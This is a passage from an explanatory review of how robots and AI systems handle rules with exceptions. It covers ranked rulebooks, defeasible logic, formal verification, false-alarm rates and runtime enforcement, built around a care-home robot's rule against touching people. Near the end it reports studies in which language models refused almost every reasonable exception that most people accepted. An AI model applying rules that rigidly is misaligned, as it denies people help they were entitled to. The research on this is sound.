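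The scores probably understate how well the models did. A model lost marks for splitting one expert rule into several correct ones, or for including a duty that the text supports but the experts left out. The experts' version is also only one of several readings. Horner and colleagues describe an experiment in which three experienced coders independently translated the same parts of Australia's Copyright Act. Only 3 per cent of their rules agreed in meaning. After they settled on a shared vocabulary, agreement rose to between 26 and 53 per cent.

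The study barely covers priorities, which decide every case where two conflicting rules apply. Horner and colleagues scored each translation on six questions, including whether it was complete and whether its conditions were right, but none covered which rule should win. Their instructions to the models did not mention an order either. In one passage, which resembles the touch rule, a company must not close a complaint, but it may if the customer consents. A model can correctly translate this as a prohibition and a permission. When a customer consents, both rules apply, and by the proof test each blocks the other, so neither holds. The permission takes effect only if somebody states that consent wins. More capable models would not change this unless someone asked them for the order, and the daughter would need to approve the order a model suggested, just as she does its suggested exceptions.

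### Counting the cost of broken rules

A rulebook is used to decide which rule a robot should break when it can't follow them all. *ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026) defines a rulebook as a set of objectives with an order that may leave some of them tied or unranked. It scores how badly an action breaks the rulebook with a formula from earlier work by some of the same researchers. Each broken rule adds 2ᵐ to the action's score, where *m* is the number of rules ranked below it.

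Suppose the designer ranks saving life above respecting a refusal, and respecting a refusal above not touching people. The penalties for breaking these rules are 4, 2 and 1. Each penalty is double the one below it, so the lower penalties always add up to less than a higher one. For example, 2 + 1 is less than 4.

| Case | Cost of touching | Cost of standing by | Cheaper option |
|---|---|---|---|
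| Passer-by | 1 | 0 | Stand by |
| Road | 1 | 4 | Touch |
| Fall | 1 | 0 | **Stand by** |
| Collapse | 1 | 4 | Touch |
| Refusal | 2 + 1 = 3 | 0 | Stand by |
| False claim | 1 | 0 | Stand by |

The three rules give the wrong verdict in Fall. The resident who has fallen and asks for help is in no mortal danger, so a robot that ignores her breaks none of them. The designer has to add a rule to help people who ask, ranked between the refusal rule and the touch rule. The penalties become 8, 4, 2 and 1, so ignoring her carries a penalty of 2 and helping her up a penalty of 1. The other verdicts stay the same. The new rule has to be a duty, because nobody can break a permission, and so a permission has no place in a rulebook. In defeasible deontic logic, the designer could instead have written that the robot *may* help people who ask.

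The formula also compares rules that nobody has ranked. Suppose the designer adds a rule that the robot must answer call bells within five minutes, without ranking it against any other rule. No rules rank below it, so breaking it carries a penalty of 1, the same as touching someone. If the robot could reach a bell in time only by pushing past a visitor, pushing past and answering late would carry equal penalties.

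### A dying man who refuses help

The two methods give different answers in a seventh case. A man has fallen and is bleeding heavily. He will die unless somebody presses on the wound, but he tells the robot to keep away. The defeasible rules forbid contact because the refusal rule overrides the danger rule. In the three-rule rulebook, touching him breaks the refusal rule and the touch rule, for a total penalty of 3, while standing by carries a penalty of 4, so the robot presses on the wound.

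The disagreement arises because the designer ranked refusal above danger in one method and below it in the other, though either method can use either order. If the rulebook ranked refusal first and life second, touching the man would carry a penalty of 5 and standing by a penalty of 2. Under the four defaults in the previous method, emergencies override refusals, so the robot would touch him as well.

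Swapping the order of the two rules doesn't change the verdict in any of the original six cases, because none involves both danger and a refusal. The daughter could therefore approve all six verdicts without knowing which order she had been given. The order matters because in England, an adult with the mental capacity to decide may refuse treatment even if refusing means death, but a man in shock may lack that capacity, and a robot cannot assess it. The daughter might not be the right person to choose the order, since the man on the floor may not be her father.

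A designer can look for such gaps by taking each pair of rules with opposite conclusions and finding a case where both apply. The four defeasible rules make four such pairs. Road and Collapse test danger against the touch rule, and Fall tests the request against the touch rule. No case tests refusal against danger, or refusal against a request, as when a resident asks to be helped up and then changes her mind halfway. Ten rules for contact and ten against would make 100 pairs to check, far fewer than the million or so combinations of twenty conditions. Checking pairs would still miss a conflict in which the right order depends on a third circumstance.

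### Ranked rules on the road

Careful drivers sometimes break traffic rules. Drivers must not cross a solid line in the middle of the road, but if a stalled car blocks the lane, most would check for oncoming traffic and go round it. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (Manas, Keser and Knoll, 2025) describes two ways to let a self-driving car do the same. One adds a layer of exceptions to the rule, including one that lets the car cautiously cross the line to pass a stalled vehicle. The other uses a rulebook, under which the car crosses the line as the lesser evil.

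In *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026) prefer ranking the rules because listing every possible conflict in advance is cumbersome and often intractable. In their example, a car comes up behind a broken-down vehicle. Avoiding a collision ranks first, making progress second and staying in lane third. The planner grades how badly each possible path breaks each rule, then compares the paths on the highest-ranked rule, moving on to the next rule only if they tie.

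| Path | Collision | Lack of progress | Leaving the lane | Rules broken, at 4, 2 and 1 | Grades combined in one number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes and returns to its lane | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Passes but does not return | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Gets furthest but does not return | 0 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| Stays in lane and makes little progress | 0 | 5 | 0 | 2 | 20 |
| Collides | 1 | 4 | 0 | 6 | 48 |

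The grades come from Halder and colleagues, and by these grades the best path is the one that passes the obstacle and returns to the lane. The last two columns are calculated from them. Counting only whether a path breaks each rule, with weights of 4, 2 and 1, would favour the car that stays behind the obstacle, because even the best overtaking path loses a little progress and also leaves the lane. A robot that counted this way would treat steadying a resident for a second the same as gripping her for a minute.

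The final column combines the grades into a single number that a computer can use to search for the best path. Each rule gets its own block of binary digits through *bit-shifting*. Leaving the lane has grades from 0 to 3, which take two digits, and progress has grades from 0 to 6, which take three. The combined number is therefore 32 times the collision grade, plus 4 times the progress grade, plus the lane grade.

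A strict ranking of rules can be far too sensitive to small differences when violations are measured exactly. Halder and colleagues give the example of two paths, one with violation scores of 3.005 and 100 on two rules, and the other with 3.006 and 2. The first path wins because it is better by 0.001 on the higher rule, even though it is much worse on the lower one. Sorting the scores into bands removes such tiny differences, so that going over the speed limit by half a kilometre an hour counts the same as going over by one. But somebody has to choose the bands, and when two scores fall into the same band, a lower rule can reverse the original order of the paths.

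Other planners favour higher-ranked rules without always putting them first. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner that puts its rules into four tiers and penalises violations of the higher tiers much more heavily. It replans ten times a second, and solving the tiers one after another would take longer than solving them together. The penalties grow with the square of the violation, so small violations add very little. With invented weights of 100 for safety and 1 for comfort, overstepping a safety limit by 0.1 gives a penalty of 100 × 0.01 = 1, while overstepping a comfort limit by 1.1 gives 1.21. The planner would accept the small safety violation to avoid the larger discomfort. Hajieghrary and colleagues acknowledge that a large enough benefit in a lower tier can outweigh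 a higher one, and they do not claim that the planner is formally safe. If the touch rule were in a higher tier than a rule about punctual meals, the robot might still brush lightly against residents when lunch was very late.

However a planner applies a ranking of rules, the same ranking may not suit every situation. Chang and colleagues compared their ranking with people's choices between pairs of possible paths in 92 traffic situations, and it matched them about 81 per cent of the time. That is close to what one could hope for, since the typical individual agreed with the group's choice only about 84 per cent of the time. When the researchers adjusted the ranking for each situation, agreement rose to about 86 per cent. They scored each adjusted ranking on the same choices they had used to fit it, so at least some of the gain is probably overfitting.

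One of their examples is more persuasive than the average. Several pedestrians walk very close to the car, and under the standard ranking it swerves to give them more room. Most people wanted it to hold its course, apparently because the pedestrians had closed the gap themselves. Chang and colleagues suggest that a ranking should take into account who caused a violation. The touch rule already does this to some extent, because *touch* covers only contact that the robot's own movement causes, so a parked robot does not break the rule when a visitor bumps into it.

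### Exceptions and outweighed rules

The passing car takes the same path under both treatments of the stalled car, but they differ on whether it broke a rule. If the ban on crossing the line has an exception, the car broke no rule, because the ban did not cover that situation. In a rulebook, the ban still applied and the car broke it for a good reason. Similarly, one can say that the touch rule has an exception for people in danger, or that a more important rule outweighs it in Road.

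In *Moral Principles*, Knoks shows that this difference is smaller than philosophers have usually thought. In his main example, which resembles Ross's, a promise to meet a friend for dinner conflicts with saving a child from drowning in a shallow pond. On one view, the duty to keep promises has a built-in "unless" that covers the child; on Ross's, the child's need outweighs the promise. Knoks models both views formally and proves that one can turn any ranking of rules into "unless" clauses without changing what anybody ought to do. For each rule, one finds every conflicting rule that is at least as strong and adds its condition after "unless".

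Translating the rulebook with life ranked first gives "do not touch a person unless their life is in danger" and "do not touch a person who has refused unless their life is in danger". The rule about saving life gets no "unless" clause. The translation also keeps the defeated reasons. In Knoks's model, a promise to go to dinner is still a reason to go when its "unless" clause is true, though a defeated one. A system built from exceptions could therefore also report that there was a reason against touching.

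A system might still ignore that reason when it decides, which matters when the robot could save someone in more than one way. If a shout would stop the resident at the kerb, the rulebook assigns a penalty of 0 to shouting and 1 to grabbing her, so the robot shouts. Under the single formula with its exceptions, both are equally acceptable, because it allows contact whenever someone steps in front of a car. The danger rule in the defeasible version would require contact if *danger* were true in all such cases, but here *danger* is defined as true only when nothing gentler would work.

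The description also affects what happens afterwards. If the robot bruised the daughter's father while pulling him back, the home might tell her that its robot had followed the rule, or that it had broken the rule to save him. She would probably expect an apology for the bruise only in the second case. Halder and colleagues require an operator or an automated check to approve a deliberate violation before the car carries it out. Without approval, the car performs a fail-safe manoeuvre that at least avoids a collision. Approval would help when a robot was about to push past a visitor to reach a bell, but at the kerb a person would have no time to give it.

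Software for judging violations after the event can blur the distinction. In *Mind the Gaps*, Galileo Sartor, Wyner and Contissa (2025) simulated vehicles at junctions under part of the British Highway Code. A monitor, like a traffic camera, records a *potential violation* whenever a vehicle enters on a red light. A second program, the validator, then checks whether the vehicle had permission. If it did, as an ambulance would, the violation is *mitigated*; otherwise it is *punishable*. But an ambulance with permission to pass a red light has arguably violated nothing, whereas a driver who speeds because of a medical emergency has broken the law and may have a good excuse. Sartor and colleagues mention such a driver, but the validator's two rules check only for permission, so they would class the driver's violation as punishable.

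A care home could avoid the confusion by using the same two stages. The robot would log every contact, and a nurse would later mark each one as covered by an exception, a justified breach or a mistake. The daughter could then see how often the robot had broken her rule for a good reason, and decide whether any of those reasons should become exceptions.

Some reasons should count for nothing, which no ranking can express. Knoks's example is a promise extracted by threat of force. If promises can only be outweighed, the victim still has some reason to keep this one, which seems wrong. The threat cancels the promise, or *undercuts* it, a term Knoks takes from the theory of knowledge. A resident is in a similar position if a visitor has bullied them into asking the robot for a lift.

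A false claim raises the same problem. Suppose the designer adds a rule that the robot must act on reported emergencies, and ranks it just above the touch rule. When the visitor lies about a seizure, standing by carries a penalty of 2 and touching a penalty of 1, so the robot pins down a calm resident. Ranking the new rule below the touch rule would protect him, but then a nurse's truthful report alone would never make the robot touch anyone. The report should count unless the robot can see that it is false. Knoks's third model allows this by combining a ranking with "unless" clauses, so the designer would still have to write some exceptions into the rules.

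## Proving that a system obeys a rule with exceptions

However the designer writes the exceptions, somebody has to show that the robot keeps to them. A verifier needs a formula that stays the same throughout the proof and a model of what can happen in the care home. The model allows many *runs*, which are sequences of moments that record details such as who is within reach and whether the robot is touching them. The robot passes if the formula is true on every run and fails otherwise.

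Engineers can also use a bad run to find what to repair. Calinescu and colleagues describe a design for ALMI, their home-help robot, that mistakenly let the robot finish its current task before dealing with an emergency. The verifier produced a run in which the user falls while the robot is fetching ingredients. The robot abandons the ingredients after three ticks of the model's clock and calls for help after five, which breaks its four-minute limit.

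Defaults fit badly into this scheme. An engineer might argue that the robot will bruise nobody at lunch because the touch rule forbids contact, so the arm stays folded. But if the robot learns that a visitor is choking, contact is no longer forbidden and the argument fails.

The engineer can fix that by adding choking to the model, so that the verifier also checks lunches at which somebody chokes. A new exception causes more trouble because it changes the formula. If the daughter decides in March that the robot may steady a resident who stumbles, a proof from February is about her old rule.

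### Freezing the rules

The usual repair is to treat the rules as finished for the time being. The designer assumes that the exceptions accepted so far are the only ones, translates the rules into ordinary logic, and has the verifier check the result. After each new exception, the designer does it all again. The four defaults for the care home become

*always* (*touch* → (*emergency* ∨ (*fallen* ∧ ¬*refuses*)))

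Here *emergency* means that the robot has detected an emergency, since a default responds only to what the robot knows.

The same repair works for ranked rules. *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning* (2026) encodes laws for robots in defeasible deontic logic. Once the designer fixes the rules and their ranking, each combination of facts has a fixed verdict, and the verifier can use a table of these verdicts.

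Translating by hand every time can lead to mistakes. Baral and Zhao (2008), in *Non-monotonic Temporal Logics that Facilitate Elaboration Tolerant Revision of Goals*, present a language in which people change a goal only by adding rules, and a fixed procedure does the translation. In their example, John asks an office robot for coffee, then remembers that the machine was broken yesterday and adds that tea will do if it still is. A colleague tells him that a new machine is on its way, so he adds that he wants coffee if it has arrived. He withdraws none of these instructions, and the procedure combines all three into one goal: bring tea if the old machine is broken and the new one has not come, otherwise bring coffee, and then return.

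Each rule carries a label, and a later rule becomes an exception by naming the label of the rule it qualifies. For the care home, the designer might write:

- rule *a*: normally, if someone is near, do not touch them
- rule *b*, an exception to *a*: if there is an emergency, touch them
- rule *c*, an exception to *b*: if a nurse is already helping, nothing is required

The translation is

(*near* ∧ ¬*emergency* → ¬*touch*) ∧ (*near* ∧ *emergency* ∧ ¬*nurse* → *touch*)

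with *always* in front. Rule *b* is a *strong* exception, which reverses the rule it qualifies. Rule *c* is a *weak* one, which lifts a requirement and puts nothing in its place. In their earlier *Non-monotonic Temporal Logics for Goal Specification* (2007), people had to declare in advance which kind of exception a rule would have.

Whether an exception is weak or strong determines how much the designer has to prove again. Baral and Zhao show that adding a weak exception never makes a goal harder to meet, so a robot that met the old goal also meets the new one. If the exception is strong, a robot that met the old goal may not meet the new one.

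| Change to the rules | Does a robot that obeyed the old rules obey the new ones? | What to prove again |
|---|---|---|
| Allow contact in an emergency | Yes | Any promise that relied on the robot never touching anyone, such as one about bruises |
| Require contact in an emergency | Not if it stood still | What the robot does in emergencies |
| Add a separate rule about answering call bells | Perhaps not | The new rule, together with the old ones |

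The verifier can also expose a missing priority. Suppose the designer writes the refusal rule as another exception to *a*, beside rule *b*. For the bleeding man who refuses help, the formula then both requires and forbids contact, so no robot can pass until the designer decides which rule takes priority. *A Non-Monotonic Goal Specification Language for Planning with Preferences* (Son, Pontelli and Baral, 2012) expresses goals in default logic, so that people can state conflicting goals and rank them.

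Some proofs cover future revisions to the rules. *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms* (2026) proves that when somebody states a prohibition and later a narrower obligation, the obligation becomes an exception to the prohibition. A strictly narrower prohibition likewise becomes an exception to an obligation, whichever came first. The proofs assume that anything nobody has allowed is forbidden, but they also hold under the opposite assumption once somebody has stated at least one norm. With results like these, the daughter could know in advance how her next instruction would combine with the touch rule, but she would still need a new proof that the robot would carry it out.

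### Treating some moments as normal

Another approach keeps the rule short and weakens the word "always". *A One-Pass Tree-Shaped Tableau for Defeasible LTL* (Chafik, Cheikh-Alili and colleagues, 2021) extends *linear temporal logic* (LTL), a standard logic for describing runs. The extended logic ranks the moments of a run by how normal they are and adds a second "always" that covers only the most normal future moments. The touch rule would then forbid contact only at normal moments. A moment when a resident steps in front of a car would count as abnormal, so holding them back would not break the rule.

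Somebody has to supply the ranking, because if the verifier checked only whether some ranking makes the rule true, nearly every robot would pass. Even a robot that grabs people all day and rests for one moment at midnight would pass, since ranking that moment as more normal than all the others makes it the only one that counts. To prevent this, the designer has to say which moments are abnormal, which amounts to listing the exceptions again.

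The automatic methods are also incomplete. Chafik and colleagues give a procedure that decides whether any run, with any ranking, could make a formula true. It handles a fragment of the logic that omits the defeasible "always", so it can't check the touch rule in this form. An earlier paper, *On the Decidability of a Fragment of preferential LTL* (2020), proved that a program can settle such questions for one fragment. *Temporal Many-valued Conditional Logics* (2024) combines the ordinary temporal operators with a notion of what is typical, but leaves extending its existing software encodings to future work. Baral and Zhao's procedure produces ordinary LTL, for which engineers already have mature tools, so it is the more practical choice for a robot today.

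### Every exception needs a detector

Troquard and colleagues point out that some statements in SLEEC rules are true because of what the robot senses and others because of what it ought to do. A proof derives the obligations from the sensed statements, which it assumes are true. Every exception the daughter adds therefore relies on a detector that the proof does not check.

Real emergencies are so rare that even a good detector's alarms are mostly false. Suppose the robot comes within reach of somebody 100,000 times, and one of those encounters is a real emergency. If the detector gives a false alarm in 1 per cent of the others, it permits about 1,000 unjustified contacts and one justified contact. The table assumes that the detector never misses the real emergency.

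| False-alarm rate | Wrong contacts in 100,000 encounters | Share of contacts that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 1% |
| 0.01% | 10 | 9% |
| 0.001% | 1 | 50% |

In a home where the robot has 500 encounters a day, it would reach 100,000 in 200 days. At a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, it would wrongly take hold of somebody about five times a day.

Whether that is acceptable depends on the kind of contact. With 1,000 false alarms for each real one, acting on an alarm is worthwhile only if missing an emergency is more than 1,000 times as bad as touching someone needlessly. Many relatives might accept 1,000 brief tugs on a sleeve to save one person from a car, but they would be unlikely to accept chest compressions, which can break ribs, on 1,000 sleeping residents. The daughter approved first aid in Collapse on the understanding that the man was not breathing,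 and nobody asked her about first aid for people a camera wrongly identifies as being in his condition.

If two detectors make independent errors and each has a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, requiring them to agree cuts the rate to 0.01 per cent, or ten wrong contacts. But if each catches 90 per cent of real emergencies, they agree on only 81 per cent. Their errors may also not be independent, because a thick blanket can hide a resident's breathing from both cameras.

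It also takes a long time to show that a detector is good enough. By a standard statistical rule, 300,000 ordinary encounters without a false alarm would give 95 per cent confidence that the false alarm rate is below 0.001 per cent. At 500 encounters a day, that would take about twenty months. Hardly any of those encounters would be emergencies, so the designer would have to stage some to find out how many the detector misses.

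### When the robot cannot tell

A detector's result is often unclear because the light is poor or the resident mumbles. The robot can then follow the touch rule, apply the exception, or stop and call a person.

| What the robot cannot tell | Keep the rule | Apply the exception | Stop and call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the car will reach the resident (Road) | The resident may die | The robot may hold someone back needlessly | Nobody arrives in time |
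| Whether a man on the floor is breathing (Collapse) | He may die | He may get chest compressions in his sleep | He gets help if a nurse is close by |
| Whether he said "help me" or "leave me" (Fall or Refusal) | He may wait on the floor | The robot may lift him against his will | A short wait, then a person asks him |
| Whether a visitor's report is true (False claim) | A sick resident may go without help | The robot may pin down a calm resident | A nurse looks for herself |

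Calling a person is the best answer in the last two rows and reasonable in Collapse. It is useless in Road, where the designer has to choose another answer beforehand. Applying the exception is probably right in Road because a needless tug does little harm compared with a death, as long as the contact is only a tug. A single policy for every unknown would be simpler to prove but worse for the residents.

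Calling can also cause false alarms, and if the robot calls a nurse five times a day for nothing, the nurses will start to ignore it. But the robot can detect with certainty that it has no clear reading, so a verifier can check that it always calls within, say, ten seconds of losing one, though not that anyone comes.

A reading can also go out of date. Calinescu and colleagues note that consent may need renewing only every few days or weeks, whereas a robot takes new readings several times a second. In Refusal, the formula has to state how long "don't touch me" lasts. If it lasts only while the man is speaking, the robot will reach for him as soon as he pauses. If it lasts all week, what he said on Monday will still keep the robot from touching him on Thursday, unless a new request cancels it.

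### Who controls the evidence

A faulty detector makes mistakes at random, but a lying visitor chooses when to lie and to which resident. The false-alarm rate, measured on ordinary days, therefore doesn't show how often visitors will lie. Anyone who controls the evidence for an exception can decide when it applies, and in False claim that evidence is whatever the visitor says.

Using a camera instead of relying on the visitor's word makes lying harder, but anyone who can influence what the robot sees or hears may still be able to deceive it. For each exception, the designer should therefore ask who could produce the evidence and what they might gain. One precaution is to let the robot respond to a report by going to look or fetching a nurse, but allow physical contact only on evidence it has detected itself. The drawback is that when an honest nurse behind a door calls out that a resident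 is about to fall, the robot will waste time checking.

Robots that take instructions through a language model face the same problem. In *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025) keep users' instructions away from the model that writes the safety specification and prove that the robot's plan will meet that specification. They acknowledge that the robot's safety still depends on whether the specification matches what the designer meant.

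### Limits that hold inside an exception

The designer can also limit the harm that a wrongly applied exception does. Let *force* be the force of the robot's arm on a person. A cap of 60 newtons, about the weight of a six-kilogram bag, gives

*always* (*force* ≤ 60)

This formula has no exceptions. It remains true whether an emergency is real, mistaken or invented, because the proof needs no information about people.

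| Formula | What the proof assumes about the equipment | If a detector errs or a visitor lies |
|---|---|---|
| The robot touches someone only in a real emergency | The detector never gives a false alarm | The formula may be false |
| The robot touches someone only when its detector reports an emergency | The software follows the detector's output | Still true, but the contact may be needless |
| The robot never presses harder than 60 newtons | The motors and force sensor work | Still true, and it limits the injury |

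The cap also rules out some kinds of help. Chest compressions on an adult take several hundred newtons, so a robot that obeyed this cap could not give first aid in Collapse and would have to fetch somebody. The designer could set a higher cap for that exception alone, but then a robot that wrongly judged that someone had stopped breathing could break one of their ribs. A designer who wants a proof has to choose a number, whereas a school can tell its staff to use no more force than necessary and trust them to judge how much that is.

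A cap on duration works similarly. If every contact ends within ten seconds, 1,000 wrong contacts add up to less than three hours over the 200 days. But the robot must not let go of a resident while the car is still coming, or drop someone it has half lifted. It would be safer to require the robot to check its detector again after ten seconds, then either hold on or lower the person gently. This weakens the proof, since the robot could keep holding on if its detector stayed wrong, so the designer might add an outer limit of a minute.

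The designer could also cap the number of contacts, for example by making the robot wait for a nurse's approval after two in a day. With five false alarms a day, the robot would probably reach the cap before lunch and be unable to help in a real emergency that afternoon. A cap is therefore sensible only when false alarms are already rare.

### Enforcing "unless" while the robot runs

Proving anything about a whole robot, with its cameras, motors and learned software, is difficult, but a small separate program can monitor the robot and intervene. De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, built such a program for a humanoid robot that helps patients with diabetes in a rehabilitation centre follow their diet and exercise plans. The program holds nine SLEEC rules. Whenever a condition changes, it works out what the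 rules require and orders the robot to comply, overriding the robot's own plan.

De Sanctis and colleagues tested the system on 750 random combinations of conditions, and it gave the response the rules required every time. The whole process took 76 milliseconds on average and never more than 104. A car travelling at 30 kilometres an hour covers about 60 centimetres in 76 milliseconds, so at the kerb the time spent on rules would probably matter less than the time spent noticing the car and moving the arm. Applying the rules took under two milliseconds. That time grows roughly with the square of the number of clauses, but it would stay short for a set the size of the care home's.

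De Sanctis and colleagues had the test program supply the conditions directly, instead of having a camera recognise them, to keep errors of perception out of the results. This shows that the program being tested responds correctly to correct readings, but the calculation about false alarms still applies to a robot that has to take its own readings. The researchers also ran one of the rules on a real humanoid robot as a demonstration.

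A perfect score also doesn't show that the rules are right. The mealtime rule applies when a patient is not ready to eat. The robot reminds the patient, unless they are asleep, in which case it wakes them gently, unless they are in the dreaming (REM) stage of sleep, in which case it lets them sleep and informs a nurse, unless they are at risk of dangerously low blood sugar, in which case it alerts the nurse. The program considers each exception only if all the earlier ones hold, which is the grouping that gave the wrong result for Fall and Collapse. It therefore sends the low-sugar alert only for a patient in REM sleep, while a patient at the same risk who is awake gets a reminder to eat. The robot's ordinary software can also alert staff to abnormal readings from the patient's smartwatch, which may cover the gap, but in any of the 750 tests that included this case, the reminder would have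 counted as correct.

Four academic experts who had published on SLEEC rules reviewed the set, and one helped add a rule for patients who complain of being tired. De Sanctis and colleagues accept that the set may still be incomplete, and that a missing rule could let the robot behave unacceptably with nothing to correct it.

The conditions in these rules can only be true or false, not "unknown". If the camera can't tell whether a patient is asleep, some other part of the software has to settle on yes or no before the rules apply. That decision determines whether the exception applies, but it is made outside the rules, where the daughter would never see it. The rule language does let a writer have the robot call a person, for example by requiring it to wake a patient "within 5 minutes, otherwise alert nurse", but the prototype on the humanoid robot does not enforce such time limits yet.

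Rule writers can upload a new set of rules while the robot is working, without changing its other software. De Sanctis and colleagues expect somebody to check the new rules first by simulating random conditions, looking for rules that can never apply, and testing *invariants*. These are formulas that must hold in every state, such as one stating that the robot never has to open and close the same door at once. A cap on force could be another invariant. According to Calinescu and colleagues, keeping formal guarantees while the rules change is an open problem.

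The timing of a rule change also matters. De Sanctis and colleagues require the robot to be in a stable state before it changes what it is doing, and a robot holding a resident halfway off the floor is not stable. If she says "put me down", it has to finish lowering her before it can obey the refusal rule in full. When the daughter accepts an exception for choking, the designer should prove the new set of rules first, then upload it while the robot is idle. Until then, the robot would follow the old rules and call a nurse to anyone who seemed to be choking.

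## Leaving exceptions to a language model's judgement

Every method so far needs somebody to write the exceptions down before the robot meets them. The designer could instead give the robot's language model the daughter's exact sentence and let the model work out when she would not want the robot to follow it. A new care worker who heard "never touch a person" would not need a list of exceptions. The model can be too rigid and apply the touch rule in Road, or too loose and drop it in False claim.

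*When to Make Exceptions* (Jin, Levine and colleagues, 2022) introduced an early test, MoralExceptQA, with 148 short stories about three rules. Two are the familiar rules against cutting in line and interfering with somebody else's property. The researchers made up the third, which bans children at a summer camp from cannonballing into the pool because the splash or the noise disturbs an art tent. About 70 per cent of people would let a child jump in if a bee was attacking her. For property, 3 per cent would let a man break his neighbour's windows for $100, but 87 per cent would let him paint over a mural to stop a stranger killing his son.

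A model had to predict whether most people would accept breaking the rule. They did in 39 per cent of the stories, so a program that always answered no would be right 61 per cent of the time. InstructGPT, one of the strongest models of the day, was right 64 per cent of the time, and nearly all its mistakes came from answering no when most people would accept breaking the rule. An older model, ALBERT, was right 39 per cent of the time and never made that mistake, so it must have answered yes to every story. When Jin and colleagues had InstructGPT say what the rule was for and who would gain or lose before it answered, its accuracy rose only to 66 per cent, a gain no larger than rewording the question could produce. But a third of its mistakes now came from answering yes when most people would not accept breaking the rule.

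### One cent over the limit

DiSorbo, Ju and Aral (2026), in *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions*, gave people and models ten scenarios in which they had to apply a rule. Each scenario had six versions that broke the rule by different amounts. In one scenario, a friend baking a birthday cake asks you to buy flour for no more than $10, but the cheapest flour costs between $10.01 and $25, depending on the version. The 303 American participants each saw one randomly chosen version of every scenario, answered yes or no, and gave a reason.

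| Rule | What happens | People who would make an exception |
|---|---|---|
| Pay no more than $10 for flour | It costs $10.01 | 92.3% |
| Stop at a red light | Someone has fainted up ahead, and the road is empty | 83.3% |
| Food stamps today only for families with $150 a month or less | The family has $151 | 79.1% |
| Take back shirts only in their original condition | The shirt arrived torn | 72.7% |
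| Deliver pizza only within 10 miles | The customer lives 10.01 miles away | 59.6% |
| Deliver pizza only within 10 miles | The customer lives 25 miles away | 9.4% |

The researchers put the same questions to 13 models that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta released in 2024 and 2025. The models answered no to nearly everything, often regardless of the size of the breach. OpenAI's models refused significantly more often than people in all 60 versions, Anthropic's in 58, Meta's in 55 and Google's in 48. The models were most flexible about the red light and the torn shirt, which is mildly encouraging for Road.

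Changing the instructions did little. OpenAI's GPT-4o still would not buy the flour when told to reason from consequences, because the friend might be upset about the extra cent. Making the smaller GPT-4o-mini reason in steps cut the average gap between its refusal rate and people's from 45.3 to 40.6 percentage points.

Further training on the participants' answers, known as *fine-tuning*, worked much better. The table gives the average gap in percentage points.

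| Training | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.6 | 37.4 |
| People's yes-or-no answers | 29.3 | 16.2 |
| People's answers with their reasons | 15.9 | 21.9 |
| Answers with reasons, tested only on other scenarios | 23.6 | 15.8 |

DiSorbo and colleagues conclude that including reasons in the training data was critical. GPT-4o's results fit that conclusion, but Google's Gemini did slightly better when trained on answers alone. The two GPT-4o figures also cover different scenarios and different amounts of data, with 303 examples per scenario for answers alone and only 50 for answers with reasons. OpenAI's platform rejected the training data for half the scenarios, including the red light, perhaps because it involved physical danger. GPT-4o therefore never trained on the red-light scenario, which is the closest to Road.

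The last row matters most for unstated exceptions because it shows that a model trained only on flour also moved closer to people on airline tickets and late essays. The model might just have learnt to say yes more often, so the researchers checked whether its refusals rose and fell with the size of the breach, as people's did. They compared the models' answers to the six versions with people's in all 720 possible orders, and the true order fitted better than the shuffled ones for both GPT-4o and Gemini.

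A close match to people's refusal rate offers only limited reassurance about one robot. People's rate reflects disagreement among them, and a single model can reproduce a rate of 40 per cent only by answering differently on different runs. If six relatives in ten want the robot to help in Fall, a perfectly matched robot would help in six falls out of ten and leave the resident on the floor in the other four. When the researchers removed the randomness from the trained models, each gave nearly the same answer every time, and the gradation within a scenario mostly disappeared.

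The scenarios also allowed only a yes or no answer. When GPT-4o refused to buy the flour, it suggested telling the friend about the price, as many shoppers would before deciding.

### When the exception arrives late

A model might apply a rule rigidly because it takes "never" literally, or because it cannot handle rules with exceptions at all. Kirkpatrick and Sterken (2025), in *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested the second possibility with *generics*, sentences such as "birds fly" that are generally true but allow exceptions. They gave 28 models from the GPT-4 and Claude 3 period puzzles in 20 patterns from the literature on default reasoning, and compared the models' answers with experts' answers. On the 15 least disputed patterns, the best model, Claude 3 Opus, answered 96.5 per cent correctly, but three others did much worse than guessing.

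The models did worse when Kirkpatrick and Sterken asked whether a conclusion followed deductively, with no room for exceptions. From "cats are cute" and "Chuck is a cat", it does not follow deductively that Chuck is cute. On puzzles of this form, the models correctly answered "no" only 25 per cent of the time on average. They seem to have read "cats" too rigidly, as "all cats", but some may just have tended to say yes. Telling the models to reason step by step lowered the scores of the stronger ones by 11 points on average, though two versions of GPT-4o improved.

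Kirkpatrick and Sterken gave their models all the facts at once. In a care home, the car appears after the robot has already decided to keep its distance. *DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) reproduces that order of events. Its program generates conversations that set out some default rules, ask whether a conclusion holds, and then add one fact at a time, repeating the question after each. The names are invented words, so a model cannot answer from memory. The most relevant measure compares how a model that has just answered yes responds to a new fact that supports the conclusion and to one that defeats it.

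Without extended reasoning, GPT-5.1 answered correctly after 97 per cent of the supporting facts but only 3.5 per cent of the defeating ones, because it almost never withdrew a conclusion. GPT-5-mini answered correctly after only about 20 per cent of the defeating facts, but when a second question was about how the new fact affected the conclusion, it correctly answered "weakening" 95 per cent of the time. In the care home, such a model would correctly label the car as a reason against keeping away but still answer that the robot must keep away.

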